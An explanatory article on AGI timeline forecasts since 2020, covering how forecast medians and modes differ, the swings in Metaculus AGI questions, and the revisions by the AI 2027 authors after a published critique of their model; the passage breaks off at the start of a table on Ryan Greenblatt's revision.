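# When AGI timeline forecasts moved later: the lengthenings since 2020

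## What is an AGI timeline, and what counts as one moving later?

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI has no settled definition. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives a common, loose definition of it as AI that can match human abilities at most tasks. AI researchers, company leaders and hobbyist forecasters all publish AGI timelines, and since 2020 most of their dates have moved earlier, though some have moved later. In the second half of 2025, a number of well-known forecasters moved their dates later by a year or more, and during 2026 several of them moved their dates earlier again.

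These moves towards later dates, or lengthenings, are hard to measure. Two forecasters who both name 2030 may have different machines in mind, and even one forecaster can truthfully give two dates for AGI several years apart.

### One forecast, several dates

A careful timeline is a probability distribution. The forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the years in which AGI might arrive and leaves some of it for the far future, or for never. Suppose that in January 2026 an imaginary forecaster gives these chances:

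| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 8% | 12% |
| 2028 | 14% | 26% |
| 2029 | 11% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032 | 6% | 58% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 20% (2.5% a year) | 78% |
| After 2040, or never | 22% | |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median date, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, is in 2031. The 10% date, which matters most to anyone preparing for an early arrival, is in 2027. The mode is earlier than the median because AGI could arrive decades from now but not before today, which gives the distribution a long tail of late dates.

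If the forecaster then becomes more doubtful and moves eight percentage points of probability from 2029 and 2030 to the years after 2040, the median moves more than a year later, to the end of 2032. The 10% date is still in 2027 and the modal year is still 2028, so someone who asked only for the most likely year would see no change.

Journalists missed this difference when they covered the best-known forecast of the period. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. That was their modal year, as they explained in a note added in November, and their medians were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 the same group released a new forecasting model, and the Guardian, the Independent and other papers reported that the predicted date had moved later.

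In reply, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these articles compared the old mode with a different kind of number. The new figure came from running the model with every input at its median value, which can give a noticeably different date from the median of many simulated runs. The articles also attributed the result to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, but the inputs were those of his co-author Eli Lifland, who had longer timelines. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed the Guardian's story under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Its report mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" date but still compared it directly with the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's dates had moved later, but by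 less than that comparison implies.

### Which machine?

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, uses "AGI" only as a vague label for a bundle of milestones, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines one by one. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has two separate AGI questions. One was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* and is now about the first "weakly general" AI system. The other drops "weakly" and sets a harder test. Manifold, another forecasting site, gives the full criteria for that test in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

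| Milestone | Who defined it | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | An AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | An AI that can do all of a company's AI research and makes its human researchers obsolete |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
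| First weakly general AI system | Metaculus | One system that passes a Turing test (judges converse with it and take it for a human), scores 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, reaches the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, and learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, assembles a model Ferrari from written instructions, averages 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

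A setback can delay one of these targets without delaying another. If progress in robotics stalls, the date for Metaculus's general system moves later, because the system must assemble a model Ferrari. The date for TED-AI need not move, because its test consists of remote office work. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insight. According to the review, a system could satisfy the definition and still fail at most remote jobs. In a copy of the Metaculus question list from 26 October 2026, the median dates for the two questions were more than three years apart.

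One person can move two milestones in opposite directions in the same forecast. In January 2026, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model's forecast, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He doubted that progress to the Automated Coder would be as fast as the model predicted, but he also thought the model left out things that would shorten the time from there to TED-AI, such as AI that improves computer hardware.

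The AI Futures Project has also changed its headline milestone, so the dates in its headlines are not directly comparable. In April 2025 the milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a coding staff would be if every member were as good as the best, worked 30 times faster and existed in 30 copies. In December 2025 the group switched to the Automated Coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement, and in November 2026 it wrote mainly about the Superhuman AI Researcher.

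Wording matters as much in surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. As 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. The researchers also gave quite different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of arrival by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

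### Later in the calendar, further away, or less likely by a fixed date

Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster's median date for AGI is the middle of 2030, and in January 2026 it is the beginning of 2031. The date has moved half a year later, but the time remaining has shrunk from five and a half years to five. The time remaining grows only if the date moves later by more than a year for every year that passes.

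The two measures can also differ when the forecast date stays the same. Kokotajlo kept a median of 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, but his expected wait fell from roughly four and a half years to two and a half. 80,000 Hours describes the Metaculus estimate of time remaining as having dropped from 50 years to five over four years. Four years of that drop would have happened even if the forecast date had not changed. The Metaculus date then moved later by more than two years during 2025, enough to count as a lengthening by both measures.

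A forecast can also lengthen because the probability of AGI by a fixed date falls. The imaginary forecaster above started with a 45% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and ended with 37%. This is the number that matters to a government deciding whether to have rules in place by 2030, and it can change while the median stays the same. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo took his model's distribution, kept its median and widened it on both sides, which gave him a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of none by 2050. The change raised the probability of AGI by early dates and lowered it by late ones, so whether it counts as a lengthening depends on the date chosen.

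Most comparisons over time use the median's calendar date because forecasters have recorded that figure most often. Each year that ends without AGI rules out the earliest part of the distribution, which moves the median slightly later even if there is no news about AI.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Some timelines are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts an ordinary forecasting question, such as whether the Democrats will win an election, with a conditional one, such as how a Democratic win would change the chances of a stock market crash.

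AGI forecasts are usually conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2029 if nobody intervenes, and no chance if governments impose a pause first. If the forecaster thinks a pause has a 10% chance, the overall probability is 45%. If the chance of a pause rises to 40%, the overall probability drops to 30%. The overall forecast has lengthened, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

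This matters because some of the forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, until 2040. If that succeeded, the actual arrival date would move later, but the group's conditional forecasts would not change. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a November 2026 survey of forecasters' reactions, notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace. The Metaculus questions are unconditional and ask when a system will appear, regardless of what speeds it up or holds it back.

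Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group admits that its supplementary materials had implied they did, while some of its members were explicitly assuming there would be no such slowdowns. Since then, the group has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the difference between its dates from before and after that month may therefore reflect a change in what it was forecasting.

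### What forecasters watch

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four sources of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when the model answers, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. People arguing for later AGI dates have mostly argued that one of these sources was running out.

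Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. For years, AI companies improved their models by putting more and more computation into pretraining. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), the returns then began to diminish.

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first such models, and they led to the wave of short AGI timelines in early 2025.

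Inference scaling means using more computation to produce each answer, rather than to train the model. Letting a model reason for longer improves its results, but the company pays for the extra computation every time someone asks a question.

The time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it, however long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 forecasting model on the trend in time horizons, but conceded in August 2026 that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

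The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. These scores can be used to track progress over several years, even as individual tests become too easy to tell the best models apart. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast, and an uplift below 1 means the AI slows people down. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave coding uplift more weight than the time horizon when it estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive.

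### The episodes in order

The lengthenings since late 2024 were uneven. In early 2025, even *AI 2027*'s two most closely watched authors moved their timelines in opposite directions, and the general mood favored later dates only from that summer on.

| Period | What happened | Which way the dates moved |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Reports of a slowdown in pretraining; OpenAI's first reasoning models | Mostly earlier, on enthusiasm for the reasoning models |
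| Spring 2025 (February to April) | Kokotajlo names the pretraining slowdown among the events behind his change of mind; *AI 2027* appears on 3 April | Mixed: Kokotajlo's median goes from 2027 to 2028, while Lifland's goes from 2032 in December to 2031 in April |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5; the gains of reasoning models in mathematics and code carry over poorly to other work; the AI Futures Project publishes its new model | Later, among individual forecasters and on Metaculus |
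| 2026, after January | METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI | Earlier: slightly in the AI Futures Project's August update, then sharply on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development |

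## How far did crowd forecasts and expert surveys move later?

Metaculus users moved their median date for the first general AI system from April 2030 to November 2033 in the eleven months to January 2026. By October 2026 they had moved it earlier again, to November 2030. The best-known surveys of researchers and other forecasters recorded no similar swing, partly because they collect AGI forecasts much less often.

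### A lengthening in 2021

In January 2020, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users the easier of the two AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (the "weak question"). The median in early 2020 was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, though only about 20 people had answered at the start. In February 2021, the median was 2036, with half of the probability between 2029 and 2059, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). By spring 2022, the median had moved about six years later, to October 2042.

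The harder "strong question", which opened in August 2020, shows the same rise. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from 2023, plots its history. One commenter noted that the predicted date moved later throughout 2021 and then became sharply earlier. The commenter could not explain the turn, and thought that 2021 had, if anything, supported the idea that AI improves as developers make models larger, which should have moved the dates earlier. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to place the turn in a particular month.

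*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2028 for the weak question as of 31 October 2022. By spring 2023, that median had fallen to January 2026. The median for the strong question fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 over the year to spring 2023.

Metaculus users mispredicted their own site's AGI forecast by almost five years. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...* (2020), 81 users predicted what AGI date the site's top forecasters would give on July 1, 2022. Their median answer when the question closed in April 2022 was May 2035, but the top forecasters' date was June 2030.

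Extrapolating the drop worked no better. The 2023 forum post fitted a straight line to the strong question's history. The predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier per year, which implied AGI on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the predictions since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023, but by then the steep part of the drop was over.

### The Metaculus dates since 2020

The table gives the median date for each question in the copies and reports that recorded it.

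| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | – | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Probably 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
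| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Probably November 2025 | November 2027 | August 2033 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
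| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Two of the rows come from copies without a reliable date, so their dates are estimated from activity on the weak question. The copy marked "probably 2024" had 1,523 forecasters, more than in spring 2023 and fewer than in July 2025. The copy marked "probably November 2025" had three more comments than the copy of 30 October. If the 2024 date is right, the forecast on the weak question had already moved almost two years later between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, well before the lengthening that made the news.

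How far the median for the strong question moved later in 2025 depends on the starting point. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, measured from July 2031, which gives a little over two years. But the median was still moving earlier in the first weeks of 2025. The shift was three years and seven months from the low of 4 April 2030. That low doesn't look like an error in one copy of the data, because *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post from early 2025, also puts the median around the middle of 2030.

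More than half of that move came before anyone outside OpenAI could have used GPT-5 for long. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and two days later the median was already July 2032, 27 months later than in February. Disappointment with GPT-5 therefore can't have started the move, though it may have pushed the date later still.

Some of the change may also have come from new forecasters. The strong question had 1,499 forecasters in February and 1,741 in August, so about one in seven of the August total had joined in between. If the newcomers were more sceptical than existing forecasters, the median would have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind. The reasons users gave are little help in distinguishing the effect of newcomers from that of changed minds. Metaculus lets users vote on "key factors" that would make a date earlier or later, and on 30 October 2025 the weak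 question's most popular factor for a later date was a joke.

The strong question's other percentiles moved too, by very different amounts:

| Copy of | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| 9 August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
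| 26 October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Between February and October 2025, the date by which the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving moved two years later, while the 75% date moved more than seven years later. So the crowd became less confident that AGI would arrive early and much more open to it arriving very late. By October 2026, the 75% date was a year and a half earlier than it had been in February 2025.

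### Why the weak question was slower to turn

In the first half of 2026, forecasts for the two questions moved in opposite directions. The strong date moved earlier, from November 2033 in January to October 2032 in July, while the weak date moved later, from November 2027 in late 2025 to August 2028. Two features of the weak question explain why its date moved later even though it describes the easier milestone.

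One reason is that the forecast date was so near. On 31 August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that the weak system would arrive by 9 January 2026. When that day passed without an announcement, the remaining 75% had to be scaled up to 100%, so the new median was the point that had previously marked 62.5%. A straight line between the old 50% date (April 2027) and the old 75% date (June 2030) puts that point in November 2028. This is a rough estimate, and Metaculus users don't all revise their forecasts on time. Still, the passing of a few months could have moved the median to August 2028 without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI.

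The strong question could lose much less probability in this way. In August 2025 its 25% date was November 2027, so only a small part of its distribution could have covered dates before the following July. Good news could therefore move its median earlier more easily.

The other feature is the list of tests. Under the original rules on Metaculus, the system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image alone, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. It has to take the SAT mathematics section from pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. A single system has to pass all the tests and be integrated well enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when developers credibly claim that their existing system would pass. The question's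 author and two AI experts vote on any dispute.

An AI company has little commercial reason to run this odd set of tests, and one that trains on much of the internet might struggle to show that its training data stayed within the limit on SAT papers. So a much more capable model wouldn't necessarily make the question resolve sooner. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it, citing the game and the single-system rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025.

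Some of the strong question's tests are awkward too. *Forecasting AGI* points out that most of the best models of early 2025 had no published score on the question's programming test, and suggests that the robotics test was probably the furthest from being met. But the median date was still years away, and forecasters could expect faster AI progress to help remove these obstacles before then.

After July 2026, even the weak question's median began to move earlier. By the October copy, it was almost a year earlier, and the strong question's median was almost two years earlier.

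The dates also seem inconsistent with a third Metaculus forecast, for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. On 30 October 2025 its median was 32.8 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the median for the strong question. But the strong question requires a system that can assemble a model car, which a superintelligence could presumably do. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 332 people had answered the third question, compared with about 1,800 for the strong one. Still, a commenter on the 2023 forum post had already noticed the same kind of mismatch, and it is a reason to trust the direction of these forecasts more than the exact dates.

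### The surveys mostly missed it

Katja Grace and the research group AI Impacts run the largest surveys of AI researchers. The 2047 median for machines that outperform humans at every task comes from their 2023 survey of thousands of researchers who had recently published AI papers. 80,000 Hours reports that this median was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The researchers had also been too cautious about nearer milestones. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023 they expected it around 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Because these answers date from 2023, they show the earlier shortening of timelines but not whether forecasts changed in 2025.

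Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an exceptionally good record, slightly raised its probabilities of AGI by 2042 and by 2100 in its January 2023 update (Samotsvety, 2023). The group said that some members still gave weight to sceptical estimates based on general statistical rules, but that it now relied more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. It put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and at about 28% according to 80,000 Hours, which treats the group's definition of AGI as the same as that of the strong Metaculus question.

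Other skilled forecasters expected AGI much later. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political questions, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, again under the Metaculus definition. That is almost 20 years later than Samotsvety's answer, a gap several times larger than any movement in the Metaculus date during 2025. The choice of forecasters can affect the result more than developments in AI since the previous survey.

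Only the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questioned the same people during the 2025 lengthening and again after it. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, assuming this happened before 2100. The experts' median forecast was 2050.

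That figure is much later than anything on Metaculus in 2026, but it isn't a lengthening, because the institute doesn't present it as an update of an earlier answer. The definition is also demanding, since a single office profession that AI can't do would keep it from being met.

The institute did repeat one question from the first wave, in summer 2025, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The public's answers barely changed, but among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

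Two measurements nine months apart can't establish that the LEAP panel was unaffected by the doubts of late 2025. Panelists could have become more doubtful in the autumn and recovered by spring. Metaculus's strong date was only three months later in July 2026 than in August 2025, but it had gone as late as November 2033 in between, so comparing only those two months would miss most of the swing. The panel's measurements would also miss any doubts that set in before the first wave, and Metaculus users had made more than half of their move by early August 2025. Individual panelists moved in different directions, with 15% raising their answer by more than one point and 11% lowering it by as much.

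### How large the move was

Of these groups, only the Metaculus crowd demonstrably moved its forecast later in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI. They probably also read the individual forecasters who were publishing later dates, so their shift is only weak evidence of a wider change in opinion.

The 2021 lengthening was larger than the 2025 one in calendar years, but smaller in proportion to the time remaining. In 2021 and early 2022, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about six years later, and the expected wait grew by about a third, from some 15 years to 20. Between February 2025 and January 2026, the forecast date for general AI moved three years and seven months later, and the expected wait grew by half, from about five years to almost eight.

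Both lengthenings were much smaller than the shortening between them. In the year ending in spring 2023, the strong date moved almost 26 years earlier, about seven times as far as it moved later in 2025. In January 2026, when the lengthening peaked, Metaculus users still expected general AI more than 23 years sooner than they had in spring 2022.

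## How far did the AI 2027 authors and other forecasters move their own dates?

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about three and a half years later, from 2027 to December 2030. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his by about the same amount in nine months, from 2031 to January 2035. Both recorded a reason for nearly every change, whereas most Metaculus users leave no explanation when they change a forecast. Many of the reasons concern errors and improvements in their forecasting model, and relatively few concern AI itself.

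### The medians and the stated reasons

The AI Futures Project compiled both histories in January 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timeline forecast, included Kokotajlo's explanation for his August move in its 2025 review, *AI 2027 Six Months Later*.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | No change since December 2022 |
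| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real work; the pretraining slowdown had probably made him receptive to it |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Better timeline models, and progress slightly slower than he had expected |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The new forecasting model, which he trusted over his own intuition |

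| When | Lifland's median | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the first model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems scored higher than he had guessed on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished versions of that model put the superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
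| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished model, with his own adjustments |

The last step in each table may reflect how the project recorded dates rather than a change of mind. When a forecaster named only a year, the project counted it as the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's "2030" in November therefore became mid-2030, and his more exact answer two months later looks like a lengthening of almost six months. Lifland's timeline appears to shorten by half a year for the same reason.

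### The earlier shortenings were much larger

In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the project interprets as a median of roughly 2070. By early 2020 his median was about 2050. In November of that year he gave 2030, although that date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. He moved to 2029 in 2021 and to 2027 at the end of 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI. His median had moved 43 years earlier in less than five years, and the lengthening in 2025 reversed about a twelfth of that.

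Lifland started at 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI are inclined towards early dates. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 his date was 2038, and by the middle of that year it was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why he made those last two moves, but he suspects that GPT-4 contributed to the first and that spending time with people who had shorter timelines contributed to the second.

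So the lengthening took Lifland back to where he had been in mid-2024. It reversed about an eighth of his earlier shortening.

The change looks bigger when measured by the time remaining. Kokotajlo's expected wait doubled, from two and a half years in January 2025 to five a year later. Lifland's grew from about six years to nine between April and January. That is a substantial change for someone deciding whether to start a long degree, or for a government drafting a law, even if it is small compared with the movements of 2018 to 2022.

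### The first model and its critic

*AI 2027* came with a forecasting model in two versions. The simpler one started from the length of task that AI systems could complete 80% of the time, then about 15 minutes, and extended this time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The model then added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the whole period to allow for AI speeding up AI research. The second version started from a guess at when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench and added the estimated time to close each remaining gap.

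In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was to the shape of the curve. The authors gave a weight of 40% or more to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for an endless series of doublings is

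4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A system that could do only a nanosecond of work today would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do 15 minutes of work.

The AI Futures Project answered at length in late 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a weaker system would be at an earlier, slower point on the curve. It also defends the idea of an infinite horizon. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

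But that argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and they were nearly identical over the period the data covers. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches only a few months by then. The project agreed that many different curves fit the past data.

Another of titotal's tests exposed a programming error. The model needed a figure for how much AI speeds up AI research at each point between the present (1.1 times) and the arrival of the superhuman coder (8.5 times). When titotal ran the formula backwards to 2022, it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI had been holding research back. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, but the code interpolated all of it. Halfway along, the two methods give:

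- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The model therefore had AI research running more than 60% faster at the halfway point than its author intended. Correcting this one error delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had found further problems, and the authors added a few small fixes. Together, the changes moved the median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

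The critique also showed that the simulation never used a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, though the curve took up a good part of the published method. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead. A graph the authors had shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model either. The authors accepted that they should have explained the first point better and used a real model run for the graph. They rejected titotal's broader conclusion that models this uncertain should not guide decisions, arguing that the alternative is to decide by intuition alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

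### How the December 2025 model works

The AI Futures Project replaced both versions with a single model at the end of December 2025. It has three stages.

The first ends with the Automated Coder. It still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but against "effective compute" instead of the calendar. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, that this is the amount of computation used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms and data. The change lets progress speed up or slow down. AI companies can't keep increasing their spending, chips and staff at the present rate for long, which slows the growth of effective compute, while AI that helps with research speeds it up. In the median case, each doubling of the time horizon also needs about 8% less progress than the last. The forecaster guesses which horizon an Automated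 Coder would need, and the model calculates when the trend will reach it.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Once AI writes all the code, a company still needs what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. How long the stage takes depends on how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves. It also depends on chips, because a company that can write code instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run.

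In the third stage AI does all the research, and the model estimates how fast the AI improves itself. New ideas become harder to find, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If the second effect is stronger, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. In the median case the second effect is weaker, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if the AI's research taste improved but no chips were added. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

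The project runs the model many times with different inputs to get a distribution of dates. It says that only some of the inputs rest on data, and the results are sensitive to the rest. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating time-horizon trend with a plain exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the exponential trend keeps the recent doubling time of four months, the date is 2030 instead.

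### How much of the change was news about AI?

With every input at its median, the simpler version of the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if time horizons accelerated, and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. That is where the project's figure of roughly three to five years comes from. It breaks the larger difference down as follows:

| What changed | Effect on the date |
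|---|---|
| AI gives less help to AI research before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years later |
| The leading company adds chips and staff more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Software research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers | About 1 year later |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |

The first row covers two faults in the old model. It left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the rate of software progress permanently. It also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems of the next few years. About half of that excess came from the interpolation error, and the rest from a method that would have been too optimistic even with correct code.

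Only 0.6 years of the shift can be traced directly to the performance of AI systems, whose 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model's median inputs implied. Even that figure leaves out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The lower projections for chips and staff may also partly reflect new evidence, but about how fast companies can grow rather than whether their models had stopped improving. The project says that the modelling improvements changed its views more than the new evidence did.

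One change in the new model would have made the dates earlier on its own. Lifland told AXRP that he put about 90% weight on accelerating growth in time horizons, up from 45% in the first model.

The authors moved their dates later mostly because they learned that their April forecast didn't follow from the evidence they already had. They were right to correct a mistake that had made their dates too early, but the revisions aren't evidence that AI progress stalled in 2025.

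This is truer of Lifland than of Kokotajlo, who cited slower progress in both August and November, though only "slightly" or "somewhat" slower. In December Kokotajlo still had a strong intuition that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he wrote that he was mostly following the model instead. He also thought he should err towards later dates, although he had private information that pointed to earlier ones and expected his next revision to be earlier. This suggests that December 2030 was a cautious date when he published it.

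Lifland was cautious too. In April 2025 he put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than either version of his own model, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. The corrections proved him right, so in December he made the same allowance and put the Automated Coder in mid-2032. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

### Ryan Greenblatt's revision

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised his forecast in August 2025 because of what AI had and hadn't done that year, not to fix a faulty model. He gave his reasoning in Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His forecast is for when AI research and development will be fully automated.

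| Full automation of AI research by | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
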